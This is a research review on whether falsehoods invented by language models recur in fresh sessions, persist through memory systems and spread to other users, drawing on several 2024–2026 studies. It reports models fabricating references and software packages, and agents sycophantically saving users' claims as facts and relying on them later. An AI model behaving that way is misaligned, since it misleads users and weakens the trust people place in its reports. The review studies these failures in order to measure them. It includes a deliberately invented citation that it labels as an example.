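# Do falsehoods invented by language models persist across conversations and spread to other users?

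## What would it mean for a model's false belief to persist or spread?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their answers sometimes contain false statements that no user or document supplied, such as references to court rulings, software functions or journal articles that do not exist. Researchers usually call these statements hallucinations, and most research on them concerns how often they occur and how to prevent them. A separate issue is that a falsehood may outlast the conversation, either by reappearing in later ones or by reaching people who took no part in the first.

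### How a model writes and what it keeps

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Every user of a given model version gets the same weights, and ordinary use does not change them. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this several hundred times for an answer of a few paragraphs. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. This process does not require the model to look anything up. Some products add retrieval, in which the software fetches web pages or stored records and puts them into the prompt before the model answers.

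A language model has no running record of a conversation. On each turn, the application sends it the whole exchange again with the new question at the end, and this text is all that connects one turn to the next. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of how often models make things up in conversation, gave the model the entire dialogue to date with every follow-up question. A session, meaning one conversation, therefore starts with an empty context unless the system adds stored text. When the session ends, a plain model keeps no record of what was said, including anything it invented.

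### Why models invent facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Three chat assistants each gave a different wrong title when asked for the title of his dissertation.

They trace such errors first to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the patterns of a large text collection. Their argument turns the model into a judge. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half random plausible falsehoods, and label a statement "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The share of statements that this judge mislabels, err_iiv, sets a floor under the share of falsehoods that the model generates, err:

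err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how much the model's probabilities differ from those in the training text at that threshold. When plausible false statements far outnumber valid ones and δ is small, the last two terms are close to zero. If the judge mislabels 10% of the pile, then the model errs in at least about 20% of what it generates.

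Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary, so a model cannot work out one it has not seen. For facts like these, the error rate after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, which is a standard statistical estimate of how much remains unseen. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Journal references pose a similar problem. Their format is easy to learn, so invented references tend to look right, but the pairing of authors, title, year and page is close to arbitrary.

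None of this forces a model to guess, since it could answer "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess anyway because of how they are graded in later training and testing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Under that rule, guessing someone's birthday has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know," even though the guess has only a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If wrong answers lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the guess was more likely to be right than wrong.

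*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews two other explanations: a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can be free of hallucination on all possible inputs, and evidence that human raters, whose judgments shape later training, prefer answers that agree with them. It also cites findings that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. The proof does not make any particular falsehood inevitable, and a model that can detect its own uncertainty can in principle decline to answer.

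### Fabrications, planted claims and beliefs

The term "hallucination" is too broad for the question of spread because it covers both falsehoods that a model produced and falsehoods that somebody gave it. A fabrication is a false statement that a model produced without a user, document or experimenter supplying it. A planted claim is a false statement that someone put into a prompt, a memory, a web page or a training set. Experimenters like planted claims because they know what to look for afterwards.

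Falsehoods planted by someone else and those a model invents may behave differently, as a small result from Fan and colleagues suggests. They wrote 350 short questions, some about obscure but real artworks and papers and others about ones they had made up. A question that names a made-up paper plants a false claim. Models tended to decline those questions and to guess at the ones about obscure real works. Fan and colleagues think this is probably because a real work leaves some trace in the training text, enough to make a guess worthwhile, while a made-up one leaves none. A model that resists someone else's invention may therefore still produce its own, which will already fit what is plausible to the model.

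An invented example helps explain the remaining terms. A physiotherapy student asks a chat assistant whether evening light affects recovery from knee surgery. The assistant cites a nonexistent article in a nonexistent journal (Hallworth and Idris, "Evening light and recovery after knee replacement", *Journal of Ambulatory Rehabilitation*, 2017) and adds that patients in dim rooms went home two days sooner.

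If an invented reference, such as one to Hallworth and Idris, reappears in another session, the cause may be recurrence or transmission. Recurrence means that the same weights produced the same fabrication, with nothing passed between the sessions. Transmission means that the earlier session left a record, such as a saved note or a web page, and the model in the later session read it or was trained on it. The user sees the same thing either way. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the baseline rate, which is how often the falsehood appears in sessions without exposure to it. If 3% of unexposed sessions cite Hallworth and Idris, and 3% of exposed sessions do too, the exposure has had no visible effect.

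Here, a "false belief" means a falsehood that a model asserts or relies on across varied questions. The term implies nothing about inner experience. A single wrong answer is the weakest evidence of a false belief, because it may be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three wrong birthdays, but a different one each time. Getting the same wrong answer to differently worded questions is better evidence. The student might ask which journals have published on ward lighting, or who has studied dim rooms after surgery, and get Hallworth and Idris each time. The questions can't name the article, because the model might then just repeat it from the prompt. The most demanding test is whether the model relies on the falsehood in a later task. Asked to draft a lighting schedule for a ward, with no request for sources, the model dims the lights at seven because of the two days this supposedly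 saves. Reliance is also the most worrying in practice, since the reader of the schedule sees no reference to check.

### Five routes back

Hallworth and Idris could reappear by five routes. They differ in what carries the article and in who can come across it.

A second student, in another city, asks the same model version a similar question. Because the weights are the same, the model may produce the same combination of names and title again. This is recurrence, and deleting the first student's conversation would not prevent it.

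A false belief saved in one user's memory can persist across that user's sessions without reaching other users. Memory is text that a system saves from earlier sessions and puts into the prompt of later ones. For example, the assistant might save a note that the student is writing about evening light and relies on Hallworth and Idris (2017). The next week, the session starts with that note in the prompt, and the model treats the article as background about its user.

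*Shared state.* Some systems reuse stored text, code or conversation history for more than one user. A hospital department's assistant might keep a shared file of useful references, and a colleague of the student could get the article from it. Models that work as agents, using tools to carry out tasks over many steps, also pass text to one another. For example, one agent may start its work from another agent's literature summary.

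*The public web.* The student posts the finished essay online. A model with web search, perhaps from another company, retrieves the page and cites the article to a stranger. Publishing an accepted falsehood where others can read it, or saving it to a shared file, is write-back. It also makes the falsehood look sourced, because a page now mentions Hallworth and Idris, for whom the first model had no source.

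A falsehood could also spread through the training of later models, because developers collect web pages as training text. If the essay is among them, the article may be encoded in a new model's weights. That model could then produce it for any user, without search or memory. Kalai and colleagues derive their bound for error-free training text, and they expect even higher error rates when the text contains errors.

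These routes can combine. A saved note can feed an essay, the essay can feed a search result, and both can end up in a training set. But for every route except the first, something has to store the falsehood, a later session or training run has to pick it up, and the model has to accept it. A high fabrication rate produces more falsehoods that could persist or spread, but it does not show that any of the later steps happens often.

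### How common fabrication still is

Fan and colleagues built their benchmark to be difficult for models that can search the web. Of its 950 opening questions, 200 are on programming and 250 each are on legal cases, research findings and medical guidelines. A second model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge looks up each source, reads the full text where it can, and marks the claim as hallucinated if the source does not exist as cited or does not support the claim. For programming, the judge marks whole answers, checking for packages and functions that do not exist.

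The strongest configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average hallucination rate of 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. The weakest model, GPT-5-nano, reached 85.1%. The results for the research questions also separate bad references from bad descriptions of real references.

| Configuration | Average rate, all four domains | Reference wrong or nonexistent (research questions) | Source does not support the claim (research questions) |
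|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 38.2% | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 30.2% | 7.0% | 29.5% |

An article like Hallworth and Idris belongs in the middle column, where search removed about four-fifths of the failures. Search did much less to reduce those in the last column, where real articles are credited with findings they do not contain. These are harder for a reader to catch because the reference is real. The last column is also less certain, because the judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of its verdicts about content, compared with 97.0% of those about references. Random word choice explains little of these results, since Opus 4.5 scored 60.0% with the randomness turned off and 59.6% with it on.

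Those models date from late 2025, and newer ones do better on the available measures. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) originally had 6,000 hard factual questions on 42 topics. Models gained a point for a right answer, lost a point for a wrong one, and scored zero for declining to answer. At its launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have the lowest hallucination rates on the revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), at 4% and 11% respectively.

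Those percentages are shares of the questions that a model did not get right, not of all questions. Carbon's net score of 54, together with its 11%, implies that it answers about 59 questions in 100 correctly and 4 or 5 wrongly, and leaves the rest unanswered or half-answered. Short factual questions are easy to decline, and Fan and colleagues found that models declined far more often on them than in long, sourced answers. The figures therefore do not mean that fabrication has fallen from 30% to 4% in a year.

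Developers' own figures can also change after publication. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its first archived copies and 2% a few hours later, while the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had fixed the numbers to reflect its best estimate of available performance.

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on coding requests, including some that involved plausible but nonexistent software. Even the model with the lowest hallucination rate invented standard library methods for a task that had a proper solution. The largest models added details typical of real documentation to their inventions, such as a version number or a quotation from a vendor's manual. Such details make a fabrication more likely to get past a quick reading and end up in a file or on a web page.

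Errors can accumulate within a single conversation. Fan and colleagues found that the hallucination rate rose from turn to turn in legal, research and medical conversations. It fell in programming conversations, apparently because those narrow from building something to repairing one function. On the research questions, the share of wrong references from the first turn that came back later ranged from about 4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner (16 of 433) to about 20% for GPT-5.2 (34 of 166). Fan and colleagues attribute this to the model reading its own earlier mistakes in the dialogue and building on them.

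That is plausible, and the dialogue would then carry false references from one turn to the next, much as a saved note carries them between sessions. But the follow-up questions stay on the same topic, so the model might have repeated some of those references even without seeing its earlier answers. The model that plays the user also reads the dialogue and may name a false reference in its next question. Separating these possibilities would require asking the model the same follow-up question in an empty session, which the benchmark does not do.

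## Does the same fabrication return in a fresh conversation without memory?

A fabrication can still return in a session with no memory and no web search, because the model has some probability of generating it each time a user asks a similar question. The higher that probability, the more often different people will see the same falsehood.

### Why some fabrications repeat and others vary

Most fresh sessions will repeat a fabrication if the model gives that one false answer most of the probability. If the probability is spread over many false answers, most sessions will produce different ones, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Kalai.

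A model's most likely answer can be false because people made the error first and it appears many times in the training text. A model can also apply a pattern where it does not hold. For example, it can easily write the name of the software library http-response as httpresponse, and it can make the same mistake in any session that starts from the real name.

Rewording a question is a better test of how strongly a model favours an answer than repeating it word for word with the randomness turned off. Without randomness, the software picks the most probable token each time, so a repeated question gets nearly the same answer even if another was almost as probable. Rewording is also closer to what happens when two strangers ask about the same thing.

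### Agreement across prompts

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, measured how often a model changes its answer when the prompt changes but the question does not. They call this prompt multiplicity and use two measures. Ambiguity describes a whole benchmark. It is the share of questions on which at least two versions of the prompt produce different answers:

α = (1/n) · Σₖ maxᵢ,ⱼ 1[G(pᵢ(xₖ)) ≠ G(pⱼ(xₖ))]

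Here n is the number of questions, xₖ is one question, pᵢ and pⱼ are two versions of the prompt, and G is the answer that the model chooses. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. Self-consistency describes a single question. It is the probability that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produce the same answer:

SC(xₖ) = 1 − Prob[G(pᵢ(xₖ)) ≠ G(pⱼ(xₖ))]

Ganesh and colleagues treat a question as consistent if its self-consistency is at least 0.8. If nine of ten prompt versions lead to the same answer and the tenth leads to another, the answers match in 36 of the 45 possible pairs, which gives a score of 0.8, just enough to pass. If two versions lead to answers that differ from the other eight, at most 29 pairs match and the score drops to 0.64. The question would count towards ambiguity in both cases, because one version with a different answer is enough.

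They call a wrong answer to a consistent question a "prompt-agnostic error". They class all answers to inconsistent questions as randomness, even the correct ones, since another version of the prompt could have produced a wrong answer.

They tested 16 models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. For benchmarks that put worked examples before each question, they made 50 versions by reordering or replacing the examples. For those that listed the answer options in the prompt, they usually shuffled the options in 20 ways instead. One benchmark allowed neither method, so they used ten automatic paraphrases.

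On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, most models changed their answer on at least half of the questions when the options were reordered. Accuracy scores showed almost no sign of this. Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer on about 60% of the questions, yet its accuracy stayed at about 35%, varying by less than half a percentage point. Llama3-8B-Instruct had nearly the same accuracy but changed its answer on only 31%.

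One Med-HALT question concerns a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Llama3-8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options. Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary benchmark scores both models as equally wrong, although only Llama3-8B-Instruct would give many users the same bad advice.

On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, ambiguity was by contrast only about 17% to 23% for the largest model of each family, and most of the errors were consistent. Llama3-8B-Instruct, for example, kept naming Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement. Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier, but far more has been written about Parks.

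Part of the contrast may come from the method. Shuffling answer options is known to sway models, and on TruthfulQA the researchers only reordered six worked examples. However, the models contradicted themselves less on TruthfulQA even though they had more chances to, with 50 versions of each prompt compared with 20 on Med-HALT. A bigger limit is that models learn popular misconceptions from people, while an invention such as the article by Hallworth and Idris has no source in the training text.

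Many of the models are also old. Those tested range from GPT-J (2021) to Llama 3 (2024), and none has more than 30 billion weights. All the tests were multiple-choice, so there were few possible wrong answers. A model that writes freely could vary the authors, title and year of a false reference, so we can't infer from these percentages how often a current chat assistant repeats one.

### Detectors and repeated errors

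A repeated fabrication can be harder to catch than a varying one because many detection tools look for signs of uncertainty. Ganesh and colleagues examined four of these tools. Two use the probabilities the model gives to the answers, one compares the model's internal representations of question and answer, and one asks the model whether its answer is correct.

For each of the 16 models, Ganesh and colleagues compared a detector's average scores on correct and incorrect answers, and then on consistent and inconsistent ones. Across three benchmarks, they made 12 comparisons of each kind. Scores for consistent and inconsistent answers differed significantly at the 5% level in 11 of the 12 comparisons, while scores for correct and incorrect answers did so in only six. The researchers conclude that these detectors detect consistency, not correctness.

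The six positive results suggest that the two sometimes go together. But on TruthfulQA, where most errors were consistent, none of the four detectors separated right answers from wrong ones. The test used averages and fairly basic detectors, so a better tool might succeed. Still, when the model gives the same false answer every time, any tool that relies only on uncertainty has little evidence of the error, and catching it requires an outside source.

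When the researchers let models retrieve Wikipedia text, the models gave consistent correct answers more often, but many of their consistent errors began to vary. Different paraphrases of a question retrieved different documents, which changed the answers. Two users of a model with web search may therefore get different falsehoods when, without search, they would have got the same one.

### Errors made with high certainty

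A model that assigns a high probability to one false answer should repeat it more often. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors on questions that a model could also answer correctly. They asked Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 thousands of trivia questions six times each and kept those that a model got right every time. When they put these questions into other ordinary prompts, such as a request for a clear and accurate answer, about 4% to 11% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model and the question set.

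In one example, Llama 3.1 first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then answered "Arctic fox" when instructed to be truthful and accurate.

They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and how much the meaning varied across repeated answers. They set the cut-off for high certainty at the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones. On average, 9% to 43% of the errors on questions the model could answer were above this cut-off, depending on the model, question set and measure.

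To see whether high-certainty errors recurred, the researchers compared seven groups of prompts. For each pair of groups, they divided the number of questions with a high-certainty error in both by the number with one in at least one group. This ratio, called Jaccard similarity, is 0 when two sets have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. On one question set, with certainty measured by first-token probability, it averaged 0.26 to 0.41 across models. Random samples of errors, matched in size, scored 0.05 to 0.14.

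High-certainty errors therefore recur more often than other errors, though most of them did not appear under both groups of prompts. The comparison also matches only the questions, not the wrong answers given to them. A model that answered "Arctic fox" under one prompt and "walrus" under another would count as a match if it was highly certain both times. The study does not cover cases like Hallworth and Idris, because there is no correct version of that article that the model could have learned.

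About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the version trained to follow instructions, as chat assistants are, about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9. For these errors, if the first token determines the rest of the answer, two users who ask the same question would both get the same wrong answer at least 81% of the time. However, these are small models from 2024, and Simhi and colleagues did not test whether newer and larger assistants behave the same way.

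### Invented software packages

Software packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers download by name from a public registry, allow a more direct test of recurrence. Researchers can automatically check thousands of names against the registry to find the invented ones, and see whether a model invents the same one twice.

The best-known test is now mainly of historical interest. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models, all released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages in the commercial models' code did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

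The researchers then randomly sampled 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. Help Net Security's *Package hallucination* reports that 43% of the invented packages appeared in all ten runs, 39% did not appear again, and about 18% appeared in some but not all of them.

A name must usually have a very high probability to appear in all ten runs. A name that the model produces half the time would do so in about one in a thousand sets of ten runs. At a probability of 0.9, it would do so in about 35% of sets. The result suggests that some of these models were very likely to repeat certain inventions, while other inventions were close to one-offs.

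The 43% figure probably overstates how often fabrications repeat in general. The sample included only prompts that had already produced an invented name, which favors names the model is likely to generate. The prompts were also identical each time, whereas two programmers would usually describe the same task in different words. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can repeatedly produce the same invented name without memory.

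*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated the measurement of invented packages on five frontier models from 2026. It also examined the names that all five models invented and whether somebody could register them. It reports that in the older study, 81% of the 205,474 distinct invented names were each produced by only one model. Models often repeated their own invented names but much less often invented the same names as other models.

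### The same fabrication from different models

Users often compare models, so it matters whether different models invent the same thing. If two assistants from different companies cite the same invented article, a user may take that as independent confirmation. It could also look as though one model had picked up the falsehood from the other.

In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) studied this in Rust, a programming language whose packages are called crates. They gave 2,794 coding tasks to six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. About 22% of the 48,494 package references in the resulting code did not match any known package.

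About half of these false packages were modules, which are real parts of Rust or of an existing package that the model treated as separate packages. Of the module fabrications, 55.05% were shared between models, compared with 25.42% of the others.

The module errors have an obvious common cause. Python uses similar commands to load modules and packages, while Rust keeps the two apart, so models that carry over Python's conventions will make the same mistake. The shared figure for the remaining names is better evidence about inventions like Hallworth and Idris, and it is less than half as high.

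Even these names were rarely arbitrary. Many were close to real names, often differing by a missing hyphen. Among the names that appeared more than ten times, 38.9% came from other programming languages or platforms, such as "winuser" from Windows. Two models with similar training text can therefore produce the same false name independently.

Some of the overlap may come from measurement error. The ten most frequent "packages" include "tu32", "thashset" and "ttcplistener", which are ordinary Rust names with an extra "t" in front. The "t" looks left over from a tab character that the extraction program misread. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their program may mistake other text for package names. Such errors would make the models appear to share more inventions than they do.

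Models can also agree on a falsehood because a benchmark supplied it. In *Refusing the Impossible*, ten of the twelve prompts about nonexistent packages for npm, the main JavaScript registry, each fooled at least 16 of the 17 models. Across the whole benchmark, the choice of prompt explained 34% of the variance in the outcome. But the prompts supplied the fake package names, so the agreement shows only that the models accepted them.

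*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) compared 17 models on 827 questions in Arabic. Human annotators checked the answers, and the researchers calculated how much the models overlapped in the questions they failed. The overlap was 69.8% for two Qwen models and 61.6% for two Claude models. GPT-5's overlap with other models was often below 35%.

Two models count as a match if they both fail the same question, even if their false answers differ. For example, one question asks when the schistosomiasis worm was discovered, and the correct answer is 1851. If one model said 1847 and another said 1862, they would still count as a match.

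The overlap also depends on how often each model fails. The two Qwen models failed on 61% and 59% of the questions. Their failures would overlap by about 43% even if they were unrelated, so the 69.8% is well above chance, but by less than it first appears. GPT-5 failed on only 25% of the questions. Its overlap with the larger Qwen model could not exceed 42% even if Qwen failed on every question that GPT-5 did, so GPT-5's low overlap scores are poor evidence that its mistakes are unusual.

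The choice of questions increases the agreement among the models. In the first stage, Alansari and Luqman kept only questions that at least three of the models had failed, then wrote 500 more to target the weaknesses these revealed. Everyday questions would probably show less overlap.

| Study | What counts as a match between two models | Overlap (Jaccard similarity) |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | The same real module, misused as a package | 0.44 on average |
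| Zheng and colleagues | The same false package name, modules excluded | 0.16 on average |
| Simhi and colleagues | An error on the same question, although both models could answer it | 0.09 to 0.16 |
| Alansari and Luqman | An error on the same question | 0.70 for the two Qwen models, often below 0.35 for GPT-5 |

Only the first two rows concern identical falsehoods. They suggest that different models sometimes invent the same falsehood, mostly because of a shared tendency.

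### When recurrence looks like spread

The chance that two users receive the same answer can be calculated from the model's probabilities. Suppose that two people ask the same question in separate sessions, and that the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. The chance that both get the first answer is p₁ × p₁, the chance that both get the second is p₂ × p₂, and the total is the sum of the squares:

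P(same answer) = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

To find the chance that they share a falsehood, leave the true answer out of the sum. Take a question to which the model gives only false answers: one with a probability of 0.6, one with 0.2, and twenty with 0.01 each. The sum is

0.6² + 0.2² + 20 × 0.01² = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.002 = 0.402

Two strangers would therefore get the same falsehood about 40% of the time, and nearly all of these matches would be on the model's most common answer. If all 365 birthdays were equally likely, their answers would match about 0.3% of the time.

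When the two users word their questions differently, an answer can have a different probability under each wording, so each square is replaced by the product of that answer's two probabilities. Suppose the second user's wording lowers the probability of the most likely answer from 0.6 to 0.3, raises that of the second most likely from 0.2 to 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The chance of a match is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.002, or about 28%, compared with about 40% when the wording is identical.

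Rare fabrications can also recur when enough people ask. An answer with a probability of 0.01 would appear about ten times among a thousand users. Someone who later searched for that answer would find those ten cases and might never see the other 990. The falsehood would seem to have spread from one person to the next, though each session had produced it independently.

Two students can get the same invented reference from a model without anything passing between them. If the model gives "Hallworth and Idris (2017)" a probability of 0.6, the reference would appear in both students' essays 36% of the time. A reader who found it in essays at two universities might think the names and date were too specific to match by coincidence, and conclude that one student had copied the other or that the assistant had carried the reference between them. Before drawing either conclusion, an investigator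 would have to subtract the baseline rate.

Specific details that vary across unexposed sessions can still help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the model names Hallworth and Idris 60% of the time and picks the year from five equally likely options. The chance that two separate sessions both name Hallworth and Idris and give the same year is then 0.36 × 0.2, or about 7%. Each further detail that varies independently makes an accidental match less likely. A detail that always accompanies the authors' names, such as the same journal, doesn't change the probability, however specific it looks.

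## Does a fabrication carry over into the same user's later conversations?

An assistant with memory can repeat a fabrication in a later conversation, even if its model would probably not invent it a second time. Researchers have measured how often memory systems save false statements and how often models later rely on them, but they mostly wrote the false statements themselves instead of using ones that models had invented.

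### From one conversation to the next prompt

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaluMem*, divide the work of a typical memory system into four operations. Extraction turns a dialogue into short written records. Updating merges these with the records already in memory. Retrieval finds the records that bear on a new question, and the assistant answers with those records in its prompt. In symbols:

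M = U(E(D))

r = R(M, q)

y = A(r, q)

D is the dialogue, E is extraction, U is updating and M is the resulting memory. R is retrieval, q is the new question, r is the set of retrieved records, and y is the answer from the assistant A. The dialogue appears only in the first line, so when the assistant writes y, it cannot check the records against the conversation they came from.

The physiotherapy student's transcript contains both the student's questions and the assistant's answers. An extraction model that reads it could write "The student is preparing an essay on evening light after knee surgery" and "Patients in dim rooms go home two days sooner (Hallworth and Idris, 2017)." The wording doesn't show that the first record comes from the student and the second from the assistant.

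Suppose memory already holds the note "The student's essay needs evidence on ward lighting." Updating could combine this note with the false record to produce "The student's essay uses Hallworth and Idris (2017) as evidence on ward lighting." The article would then look like the student's own choice. If the student asks for help with a paragraph on hospital design a week later, the false record is as easy to find as a true one, because retrieval usually ranks records by how close their topic is to the question.

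Consumer assistants often skip the retrieval step. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all keep memories across sessions, typically preferences and facts about the user. ChatGPT can extract them at each turn, and Claude at the end of a session. The software then usually puts the same list of memories into the system prompt, the background text that comes before the user's first message. A false entry would therefore be in every new conversation, whatever the topic.

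This account relies on company documentation from 2024 and 2025 and on system prompts that users extracted from the products, so current versions may work differently. Saving only the user's preferences and personal details may offer some protection, because a journal reference would usually fit neither category. But an assistant could still save "relies on Hallworth and Idris" as a detail about the user.

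### What memory systems save

The HaluMem benchmark tests extraction, updating and question answering separately. Chen and colleagues simulated long conversation histories for 20 users and labelled the records a memory system should keep from each session. The standard version has about 30,000 rounds of dialogue, 14,948 labelled records and 3,467 questions. A longer version adds irrelevant dialogue until each user's history reaches a million tokens. GPT-4o answered the questions from the records each system retrieved, and also acted as the judge.

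The researchers also wrote false details into the assistant's replies, which the simulated user never confirmed. In one example, the assistant says the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive, but the friends were actually Linda and Joseph. A reliable memory system would not record Mark. This is the closest available test of whether a system saves falsehoods that the assistant invents, although the researchers planted these ones, and the false details are about the user's life rather than the outside world.

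The table gives results for the standard version. Zep does not let outsiders list the records from a session, so Chen and colleagues could not test its extraction.

| Memory system | True details saved | Assistant's false details saved | Required updates made correctly | Later answers wrong or invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 43.2% | 25.5% | 19.2% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 44.3% | 24.5% | 19.3% |
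| Memobase | 14.6% | 19.2% | 5.2% | 30.0% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 55.1% | 62.1% | 15.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 48.2% | 16.4% | 22.2% |
| Zep | – | – | 47.3% | 21.9% |

Every system except MemOS saved the assistant's false details at least as often as the true details it was supposed to keep. The scoring is slightly uneven, because a true detail counted as saved only if the system recorded it correctly, while a false one counted unless the system ignored it. Even so, these systems did little to distinguish what the user had said from what the assistant had said about the user.

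A low rate of saving falsehoods can mean that a system saves very little. On the longer version, Mem0 kept only about 12% of the false details, but also only 3% of the true ones. MemOS kept 71% of the false details and 82% of the true ones.

The extraction models added their own mistakes. On the standard version, no system scored above 62% for record accuracy. For Mem0, about three-quarters of the shortfall came from records that matched nothing on the researchers' list. MemOS wrote 71,793 records, nearly five times the number of labelled records.

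Updating should let a user get rid of a falsehood. If the student learns that Hallworth and Idris never wrote the article and tells the assistant, the system has to find the old record and change it. In the benchmark, the systems rarely made a wrong update, but most of them missed more than half of the required updates. Chen and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to extraction, since a system cannot update a record that it never saved. The missed updates therefore do not show how often a correction fails when the false record is already in memory.

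The last column of the table does not measure how many wrong answers came from the false details. MemOS saved the largest share of the false details but still gave the fewest wrong answers, probably because it had also saved more of the true ones, so the answering model may often have had the right record to use instead.

*MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traced wrong answers back to the stage where they began, using a set of long conversations called LoCoMo. When a system answered a question that the conversation gave no basis for answering, 97.7% of the errors began when the system wrote its records. When the conversation did contain the answer but the system got it wrong, 63.8% of the errors began at retrieval. The method assigns each error to the earliest stage that failed, so a failure in writing counts as a writing error even if a later stage also failed.

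Ha and colleagues describe how a single event can turn into a general claim. A user mentions that a friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better, and the system records that ibuprofen is effective for headaches. The system could likewise record an assistant's passing mention of Hallworth and Idris as an established finding. Their own system, MemGuard, stores facts, events and rules of behaviour separately. On HaluMem, its records were 89.5% accurate and it made 71.5% of updates correctly, so the systems in the table are no longer the best available. Both figures measure how well the records match the conversation, so a faithful record of something the assistant invented would count as accurate.

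### Whether a saved claim changes later answers

In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked claims from one chat to a second through notes that an agent chose to write. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user, and they call the failure "persistent sycophancy" when the agent saves the user's claim and relies on it later.

The PASB benchmark has 100 claims. Each appears in four phrasings, from a passing opinion to a rule for future work, and with four timings, for a total of 1,600 tasks. Sixteen models ran the tasks in two personal-agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, both of which let a model write notes about its user and reusable instructions for itself. After a first chat of five turns, the researchers wiped the conversation but kept the notes, then opened a new chat with three neutral questions.

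In one task, the user insisted that people should catalogue all their belongings and never throw any away. The agent noted in its user profile that the user prefers this method. In a new chat, the user asked for a guide to help clients start on a cluttered room, without mentioning the method. The agent told the clients to catalogue every item.

Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on four measures: whether it sided with the claim, used it in its reasoning, treated it as fact, or stretched it beyond what the user had said. A run failed a measure if any of its three answers scored 3 or more. The four failure rates averaged 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not.

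The 35.6% is a baseline, the rate at which answers leaned towards the claim when the researchers detected nothing passing between the chats. Many of the claims are opinions about lifestyle or personal disputes, which a model may share without any prompting. An answer also counted as siding with a claim if it gave the claim unwarranted equal standing. When the second chat was about a different subject, the baseline fell to 17.8%, compared with 43.4% for saved claims.

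Newer models failed less often. With Hermes-Agent, GPT-5.5 failed 70.8% of the time and GPT-6-Sol failed 15.2% of the time. In the four model families that the researchers tracked over time, the previous generation failed 75.9% of the time with a saved claim and 47.3% without one. For the latest generation, those rates were 40.8% and 16.8%. The gap between the rates with and without a saved claim shrank only slightly, from about 29 to 24 percentage points, even though the newer models failed much less often without one.

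The notes also tended to strengthen the claims. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim as a stable preference, a fact or a procedure, which gave it more authority than the user had given it. In 25.0% of runs, the note omitted the claim's source. If agents treat their own statements in the same way, "the assistant mentioned an article" could become "research shows", and nothing in a later session would indicate that the claim was unreliable.

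### Whether saving caused the difference

In the study by Mao and colleagues, the agents chose which claims to save instead of having them assigned at random, so the 32.5-point gap between saved and unsaved claims is an association that may not be caused by saving. A model is more likely to save a claim it finds convincing, and it might also side with that claim later without any note.

The agent's first reaction to the claim could partly explain both whether it saved the claim and whether it later failed. When the agent agreed in the first chat to remember or apply the claim, it saved the claim in 68.6% of runs, and the later failure rate was 69.5%. When it challenged the claim, the later failure rate was 21.6%.

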